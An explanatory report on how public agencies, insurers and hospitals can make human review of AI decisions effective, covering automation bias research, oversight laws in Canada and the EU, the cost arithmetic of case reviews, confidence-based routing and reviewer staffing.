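# How institutions can make AI decisions understandable and checkable by people

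## What a person needs in order to check an AI decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and stepping in to prevent or reduce harm. Public agencies, insurers, hospitals, banks and employers now use AI to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that an employee then confirms. Both count as "AI decisions" here, provided that the employee relies mainly on the recommendation. Lawmakers have often responded to the risk of error by requiring that a person take part. In the European Union (EU), a privacy law called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation may leave a significant decision entirely to a machine, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems. A case review is a person's check of one AI decision, before or soon after it takes effect, and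 the reviewer is the person who carries it out. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions.

A case review can involve almost no examination of the case. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a fairly simple program to compare each test or procedure with those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis and flag mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files. Internal documents covering two months of 2022 showed more than 300,000 denials, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside doctor read his record and found the test justified. Cigna called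 the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Members later sued in California, The Hospitalist reported, and Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

The doctors in this account may well have understood the decisions, since the rule was simply that the test was not on the list for that diagnosis. A person understands a decision if they can say which facts and which rule or pattern led to it, and what would have changed it. Signing off on a decision only puts someone's name under it. To check it, a reviewer compares the result with evidence that does not come from the AI, and can change the result if the two disagree.

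A reviewer can check a decision without understanding much about the system. For example, a caseworker can find an error by adding up a claimant's pay slips and comparing the total with the AI's income figure. Understanding matters more when no independent answer exists yet, as with a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because the reviewer has little to examine except the reasons for the prediction.

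### Who watches what

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as overseeing the system. Somebody must hold the role, with training for it and a place in the organisation.

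The same framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers the system's behaviour over many cases, with larger remedies, such as retraining the model or redesigning the task around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might cite patient reports when ordering the developer to retrain the model.

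No layer of oversight can replace another. A caseworker who spots a wrongly refused benefit claim can correct it, but only someone who looks at thousands of decisions together can see that refusals of self-employed claimants have doubled since the last software update. The layers therefore need channels between them, so that a reviewer who keeps correcting the same mistake can report it to people with the power to change the system. They also need a clear division of labour. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

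### Four conditions, and what they cost an institution

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Because all four are necessary, having more of one cannot make up for lacking another.

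Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. A person lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores their objections by default. The institution has to give reviewers the authority to intervene. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These are reports of feelings, but they suggest that a lack of authority may affect how reviewers see their own knowledge and role, as well as their ability to intervene.

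Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. Gaube and colleagues split the monitoring part of this into three steps that can fail separately. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors failed at the first step because they had no patient record in front of them. A new caseworker who had the complete file but didn't understand benefit law well would fail at the last. Institutions therefore have to provide reviewers with information, skills and enough time to use them.

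Self-control means the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and tedium undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The deployer designed the job, so it would be wrong to blame the overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on work design and argues that satisfying, motivating work also makes suitable intentions more likely.

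The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer must want to reduce the risk. Open malice is the extreme failure, but an ordinary conflict of roles is enough to cause trouble. For example, a personnel manager's duty to hire the candidates who look best on paper can conflict with the duty to correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. Accountability can strengthen or weaken a reviewer's motivation. A reviewer who expects to justify decisions may check more carefully, while one who must file a report after every override may learn not to override. Performance measures also affect motivation. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases, which gave them no motive to open a file.

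A deployer has to provide reviewers with authority, information, time, skill and motive. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because the amount of each that reviewers need differs between a factory robot and an admissions office. Their definition is useful for finding out what is missing, but to establish that a given office has provided enough, someone has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

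### Automation bias

The measurements are often discouraging, and the usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. When a system has been right many times, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work, so laziness is a poor explanation for either error. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what the researchers Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

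The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

Expertise makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A benefits office would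 hope for an AI that errs far less often than this, but when errors are rare, people have less motive to look for them.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measure lay above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched sides to follow the AI, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The experiment's "automation bias rate" of about 7% is the 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was correct, so it does not mean that the experts resisted 93% of the bad advice. Time pressure did not change how often such reversals happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. After filtering, the researchers had too little data for more than descriptive statistics. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports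 that human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands put to them for approval, and fewer as sessions grew longer. These were the company's own tests, and it reported them in support of an automated alternative.

These tasks differ too much for an average to be useful, but the spread shows that a deployer cannot assume its own reviewers catch most errors just because they are qualified.

### Green's objection to oversight laws

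*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. It uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment of a specific decision, so its criticism concerns the real-time layer. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize human discretion. Canada's directive, for example, reserves the final decision to a human when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They don't define this precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information.

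Green first finds that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. An agency can get around a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person with a nominal role. Letting people override the algorithm is a stronger safeguard in principle, but they tend to use this discretion badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green sees a basic mismatch behind such results. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct its predictions.

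The second finding is that a human check that does not work gives a faulty system legitimacy by making it look safe, and shifts blame onto the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had put the system's error rate at 96%. The people who had chosen the technology received little attention. Green would require agencies to justify a system, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI developers, who commonly offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance.

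The first finding does not hold in every case. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he calls the upper limit of human performance an open empirical question. The second finding is partly independent of the first, because even excellent reviewers could make a system look respectable when the agency should never have bought it.

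Other critics accept much of Green's evidence but dispute judging human checks only by the errors they correct. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a human may play in an algorithmic decision. Correcting errors is one of them, and the rest include giving reasons for the outcome, protecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying responsibility, and slowing the process down. A study that counts wrong decisions before and after a check doesn't measure these other roles. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a related argument about benefits, that a system may classify every claimant correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. A contributor to the law review site Jotwell argues on grounds of dignity that bureaucracies owe people a hearing before someone who can grasp what losing benefits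 means.

A human reviewer can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as hearing the person affected, giving reasons and taking responsibility, but a reviewer who merely signs serves none of these. A doctor who never opens the file does not hear the patient, and can give no reasons beyond those the program outputs. An official who is held responsible for a decision without the authority to change it is a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues warn against adding a human to fix an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together, and they want policymakers to state which role the person is to fill. Accuracy is the wrong measure of success when that role is to hear people out. Most defences of case review, however, claim that the reviewer corrects errors, and those results can be counted.

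### The arithmetic of a check

Let p be the error rate, the share of AI decisions that are wrong before any human check. Let q be the catch rate, the share of those wrong decisions that a reviewer detects and corrects. If reviewers check every decision, the share of all decisions that remain wrong is p(1 − q).

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right, as the judges in Green's survey did. Write r for the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after the check is then

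p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

and the check does more good than harm only if pq is greater than (1 − p)r.

The example office, an invented benefits office, makes 100,000 AI decisions a year, of which 2%, or 2,000, are wrong. A full check takes 30 minutes and costs $30, and reviewers catch 70% of errors. Checking every decision takes 50,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time staff, and costs $3 million. The reviewers correct 1,400 wrong decisions and miss 600, at a cost of about $2,140 per error caught. At the 1.2 seconds per decision reported from Cigna, one person could sign off the whole year's decisions in about 33 hours.

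The 70% figure is best read as what a well-run office might hope for. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the American food-assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, and tries 60% and 100% as alternatives. Like the 70%, these rates are assumptions, but they apply to an easier job. Four out of five flags in the simulation point to a real error, whereas the example office's reviewers must find one wrong decision among fifty with nothing to mark it. The radiologists facing wrong suggestions did worse than 70%.

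The cost of each error caught is the cost of one check divided by p times q, so it rises as either rate falls:

| Error rate (p) | Catch rate (q) | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 1,400 | 600 | about $2,140 |
| 2% | 20% | 400 | 1,600 | $7,500 |
| 0.2% | 70% | 140 | 60 | about $21,400 |
| 0.2% | 20% | 40 | 160 | $75,000 |

The 20% rows correspond roughly to the inexperienced radiologists. All four rows set r at zero, meaning that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, which makes the office's check look more effective than it is. With p at 2% and q at 70%, the check stops reducing errors once reviewers wrongly overturn about one in 70 correct decisions. If p is 0.2% and q stays the same, that threshold falls to about one in 700.

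Whether $2,140 is a reasonable price for catching an error depends on how much the claimant would lose. It may be cheap if a family would otherwise lose a year's support, but far too much for a $50 miscalculation. A more accurate AI does not reduce the cost of checking every decision, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are wrong. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the office still spends $3 million, and each error caught costs ten times as much.

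## Choosing which systems and which decisions people must check

The example office can cut its $3 million bill for case reviews in two ways. It can refuse to run an AI system that isn't good enough, or it can check only some of the system's decisions. Different people usually make these choices. Senior officials or legislators decide whether a system may operate, and the office needs a rule for choosing which cases to check only if they allow it.

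### Approval before use

Green would end the blanket rule that an agency may use an algorithm as long as a human oversees it. Under his proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first write a report showing that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The agency must publish the report, and the public must review and approve it before the agency may use the algorithm.

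Some uses fail immediately because they cross a "red line". Green puts police facial recognition in this group, however accurate it is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm performs in rigorous, open tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make the decision largely on its own, and too much human involvement may even make the results worse. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They also decide alone by default in the mixed cases, until tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. In a benefits office, adding up a claimant's income needs little discretion, while judging whether she had a good reason to miss an appointment needs much more.

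The example office assumes that its reviewers catch 70% of errors. Green's rule demands evidence about oversight, so the office would have to test this assumption before launch, for instance by giving caseworkers past decisions with known errors and counting both the errors they correct and the correct decisions they wrongly change. A written justification would also make agencies commit to one account of what the algorithm is for. Green describes how the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

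Green's process applies only when the stakes exceed some threshold, so somebody has to decide which systems qualify. Canada's federal government uses the method in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by having a person nominally approve a system's decisions.

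Before launch, the department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, with weighted questions about the system's design, the type of decision, its impact and the data. The score places the project at one of four levels. In the 2023 text of the directive, the levels carry these requirements:

| Level | Expected impact | Who may decide | Expert review before launch | Staff training | Approval to operate |
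|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | The system alone | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term | The system alone | At least one expert | Documentation | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Documentation and a course | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

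The department must publish the results of the assessment and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Unlike Green's proposal, the directive has no public vote or veto, and its 2023 text requires training but no measurement of how many errors the trained staff catch.

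Article 27 of the EU's AI Act creates a comparable duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out this assessment before first using most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, and what harm they risk. It also describes the human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval or evidence that the oversight works.

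### What approval costs, and whether agencies comply

The main drawbacks of approval are staff time, delay and the risk that an agency scores itself too leniently. Agencies pay for approval per system and for case review per decision. Suppose the paperwork, tests and expert reviews for one system cost $150,000. At the example office, that would pay for 5,000 case reviews, or 5% of a year's decisions. At an office with 1,000 decisions a year, it would pay for five years of checking every decision, so a small office might do better to skip the approval process and review every case. The harm from delay is harder to estimate. A month's wait for approval does little harm if the old procedure works well, but considerable harm if claimants are stuck in a backlog that the AI would have cleared.

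Self-scoring is the weakest part of the Canadian scheme. The department answers the questionnaire about its own project, and according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, it also selects the expert reviewers. A 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they did not know an answer, so a department could get a lower risk score by not knowing. According to a later page, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, carrying out the required safeguards does not lower a project's level. This rule is sensible because a department could otherwise promise a human reviewer and use that promise to argue that it no longer needed one.

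*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that they generally call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to developers and public bodies. Under the AI Act, developers assess their own systems for many high-risk uses. In an illustrative pass mark from one British testing framework, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of its sampled outputs acceptable. A system with nearly ten times the example office's error rate could pass. A central review body could score systems more impartially, though departments would have to wait their turn.

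There is little evidence on whether departments comply with the Canadian directive. A witness who had worked on it told parliamentarians, in testimony carried by openparliament.ca, that departments looked for the standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed one. During the directive's third review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for open data on whether institutions complied. In an earlier round, the Secretariat recorded requests for a public register of systems, better assessments and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. These requests suggest that outsiders had no good way to find out whether departments followed the rules, though they do not show that departments ignore them.

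### Legal categories, random samples and confidence scores

Once a system is running, the simplest way to choose cases for review is by legal category. A law might require a person to check every refusal, or every decision about a child. Claimants can then find out whether they are entitled to a check, and the deployer cannot quietly reduce the number of checks when money is short. But these categories are based on how much a decision matters, not on where the AI makes mistakes. If half of the example office's decisions were refusals, checking them all would cost $1.5 million, however few of them were wrong.

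A random sample spreads the checks over all kinds of case and lets the office estimate its overall error rate. If the office checks 10,000 decisions at random, its reviewers will find about 140 errors, a rate of 1.4%. This is below the true rate of 2% because reviewers miss three errors in ten. The office can correct its estimate if it has measured the share of errors its reviewers miss. Random sampling doesn't make errors easier to find, so each error caught costs about $2,140, the same as when checking everything.

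The third method, usually called routing or triage, uses the AI's own confidence. Many systems can attach a probability to each output, and the office can send the doubtful outputs to a person and let the rest through. The office can derive the threshold for doubt from the costs.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let e be the chance that one particular decision is wrong, as opposed to p, the average over all decisions. Let L be the loss if the wrong decision stands, and c the cost of the check. A reviewer prevents the loss only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, so the expected benefit of the check is e × q × L. The check pays when

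e × q × L > c, or equivalently e > c / (qL).

In the example office, c is $30 and q is 70%. If a wrong decision costs the claimant $1,500, the threshold is 30 / (0.7 × 1,500), or about 2.9%. If it costs $20,000, the threshold is about 0.2%. The average decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the office should check it if an error would cost $20,000 but not if it would cost $1,500.

This leaves out r, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If each such mistake also costs L, the check pays when

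e × q × L − (1 − e) × r × L > c, or e > (c/L + r) / (q + r).

Suppose r is 0.5%, or one correct decision in 200. The threshold for the $1,500 case rises from 2.9% to about 3.5%. For the $20,000 case it rises from 0.2% to about 0.9%, more than fourfold. When stakes are high, the $30 hardly matters, and the main drawback of a check is the risk that the reviewer will change a correct decision to a wrong one. Even a free check would do more harm than good if the chance of error were below about 0.7%. Measuring r is therefore especially important for an office that wants to check nearly everything because the stakes are high.

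To see what routing can save, suppose the AI's scores pick out 10,000 cases that contain 1,200 of the year's 2,000 errors. These cases have an error rate of 12%, and the other 90,000 have a rate of about 0.9%. With r set back to zero, three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cost of checks | Errors caught | Errors left | Net benefit at $1,500 per error | Net benefit at $20,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
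| Check everything | $3 million | 1,400 | 600 | −$0.9 million | $25 million |
| Random 10% | $300,000 | 140 | 1,860 | −$0.09 million | $2.5 million |
| Least confident 10% | $300,000 | 840 | 1,160 | $0.96 million | $16.5 million |

The routed checks cost about $360 per error caught. Checking the other 90,000 cases would catch 560 more errors at about $4,800 each, which is well worth it if an error causes a $20,000 loss but far too much if it causes a $1,500 loss. The office pays for the checks while claimants bear most of the losses, so an office that considers only its own budget will set the threshold for checking too high.

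### Evidence on dividing the work

Research on human-AI teams long focused on people who get AI advice on every case and then decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments of this general kind. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how good today's systems are. Very few of them tested routing, which divides the cases between the person and the AI in advance.

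*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a division. Online participants judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of another $20. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a score of 70% were true.

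In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people's accuracy relative to the AI's varied widely with the probability it gave. When the AI put the probability at 50%, which is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people relied too much on their own judgment and would have done better to copy the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI put the probability at 50%.

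From these results the researchers predicted how well other designs would work, then tested five of them on new participants. Full automation needed no participants, since its accuracy follows from the AI's scores:

| Design | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three broad ratings | 72.5% |
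| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its rating | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its rating | 74.9% |

The best design beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, and 1.4 of those came from dividing the cases. The other 0.2 came from showing people the AI's rating on the uncertain cases, and could easily be due to chance. If the AI's opinion adds so little on doubtful cases, a benefits office could withhold it and have reviewers decide from the file. That would remove the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues.

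Fact-checking by amateurs differs from casework, however. The prediction method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. Someone who forgets the overlap counts that evidence twice. In their mathematical model, a weak AI can then make a person's decisions worse, and if the overlap is large enough, having even a strong AI advise the person is never the best arrangement. A caseworker and an AI that read the same claim file share much of their evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar problem among professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average,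 partly because the radiologists treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Information about the patient's context did help them. Both results favour giving reviewers evidence that the AI lacks.

The gain from human judgment also shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best division of cases between people and AI using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly with web access. The share of cases that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted advantage over full automation became negligible. This calculation reuses data on how the 2024 participants behaved, and it treats all errors as equally serious. A benefits office would still send a case to a person for a small gain in accuracy if a mistake could cost the claimant $20,000.

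### Sweden's mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested routing in breast cancer screening, where errors can be fatal. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore still read every examination, and the score determined only whether a second one did too.

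Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, and 262 in the control group, or 5.0 per 1,000. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the control group.

A higher detection rate alone does not show that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. It also provides little information about women whom both the software and the single reader judged healthy. The trial therefore tracked interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of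 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is strong evidence that one well-tested score can safely cut the total number of readings by nearly half, because most examinations no longer need a second reading. But the trial tested one AI system with experienced radiologists in one country, and it can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images. It also had a way to find errors that most offices lack, because missed cancers are usually discovered later. An office that wrongly refuses a family a benefit may not learn of its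 mistake, since the family may leave without challenging the decision.

### Where routing breaks

Sending people only the decisions an AI is unsure about misses those where it is confident and wrong. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed, for example, in whether the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason first. The set-ups matched human coders' labels on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. All eight agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders on 191 questions. Some of those human labels may be wrong, since a question about a women's refuge can count as crime or as social welfare. But an office that treated agreement between runs of one model as proof of correctness would never send any of the 191 questions to a reviewer.

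Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule to all eight set-ups, sending an output to a person if its confidence score fell below 0.99. Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and those it let through were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the outputs it let through were hardly more accurate than the whole set. Across the eight set-ups, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the example office, that range would mean 900 to 41,000 checks a year, costing $27,000 to $1.23 million.

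Part of the cause was technical, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The procedure read the score at one point in the output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer. The study also did not test what reviewers would have done with the flagged cases. Even so, the result shows that a deployer can comply with a rule to "review uncertain outputs" while reviewing almost nothing. Whoever approves the system should ask for the error rate among the cases that the rule does not flag for review, and ask again after any change to the prompt or the model.

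Scores can also drift. A score that meant a 1% chance of error last year may mean 5% after a change in benefit law or an update to the model. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate scores when conditions change slowly, given data that pair the scores with the truth. Routing only the uncertain cases to people cuts off much of this data, because the office learns the truth only about cases that someone checks. It gets no data on the confident cases, where a rise in errors would do the most damage.

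Systematic errors are even harder to handle, because the rule for when a check is worth its cost treats each case separately. Suppose the AI misreads one employer's pay slips and underpays 900 claimants by $300 each. For a $300 loss, a check is worth its cost only if the chance of error exceeds about 14%. The AI is confident in all 900 cases, so none of them go to a reviewer under the rule. Yet one reviewer who noticed the mistake and reported it could prevent most of the $270,000 loss. The rule leaves out the value of what the office learns from a check about similar cases.

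The office can catch both drift and systematic error by continuing to check some confident cases at random. Checking 1,000 of the 90,000 cases it would otherwise leave alone each year would cost an extra $30,000. The sample would include about ten of the 900 underpaid claimants, and reviewers with a 70% catch rate would almost certainly notice at least one. If the mistake affected only 90 claimants, the chance of noticing at least one would be about half. Reviewers may also catch fewer than 70% of such errors, since they may misread the same pay slips the software does.

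## Staffing the review of individual decisions

Once the example office has chosen which cases to check, it needs people who can check them. Its figures so far are based on a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each case and catches 70% of the errors. An office under pressure can cut that time without changing its written procedures. European law describes in some detail the kind of people reviewers should be, but does not specify how many an office needs.

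### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The Act divides the duty between the developer and the deployer. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

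Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and authority match two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but the Act does not cover the reviewer's motives or mention time. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time for each case, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

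The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Recital 73 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver can therefore apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

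Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and access to essential services. The date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate is 2 August 2028.

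According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European benefits office that bought its system in 2026 could therefore wait until 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to make staff literate in AI. Organisations must now "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers.

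### How many reviewers an office needs

The number of reviewers follows from a simple formula:

staff = cases × minutes per case / working minutes per person

A full-time reviewer at the example office works about 1,667 hours, or 100,000 minutes, a year. Since the office also makes 100,000 decisions a year, it needs one reviewer for every minute it wants to spend on each case. Each reviewer costs $100,000 a year. With a working day of 450 minutes, the choices look like this:

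| Minutes per case | Reviewers | Cost a year | Cases per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | $3 million | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million | 45 |
| 5 | 5 | $500,000 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $150,000 | 300 |
| 0.02 (1.2 seconds) | 0.02 | $2,000 | 22,500 |

An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq contrasts two reviewers. One has the time and backing to disagree with an output, while the other is formally allowed to reject it but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. At 300 items a day, the second reviewer has a minute and a half for each, barely enough to open a claim file and find the pay slips.

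The formula does not show how many errors a shorter check would miss, so an office has to measure that itself. If a ten-minute check caught 25% of errors, it would cost $1 million and catch 500 errors at $2,000 each, compared with $2,140 each for the full check. A manager who looked only at these averages would choose the shorter check, but it would leave 1,500 wrong decisions in place, compared with 600 for the full check. The full check catches 900 more errors for another $2 million, or about $2,220 each, and is worth the extra money if a wrong decision costs a claimant more than that.

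A staffing plan can also be too optimistic if it overlooks time spent on other work or assumes that cases arrive evenly. "Working minutes" has to mean minutes spent on cases. If meetings, training and reporting faults take up a fifth of the reviewers' time, the office needs 37 or 38 people rather than 30 for a 30-minute check. If claims rise by half in one month, the same 30 reviewers have only 20 minutes for each, so they will have to check less thoroughly unless the office lets a queue build up.

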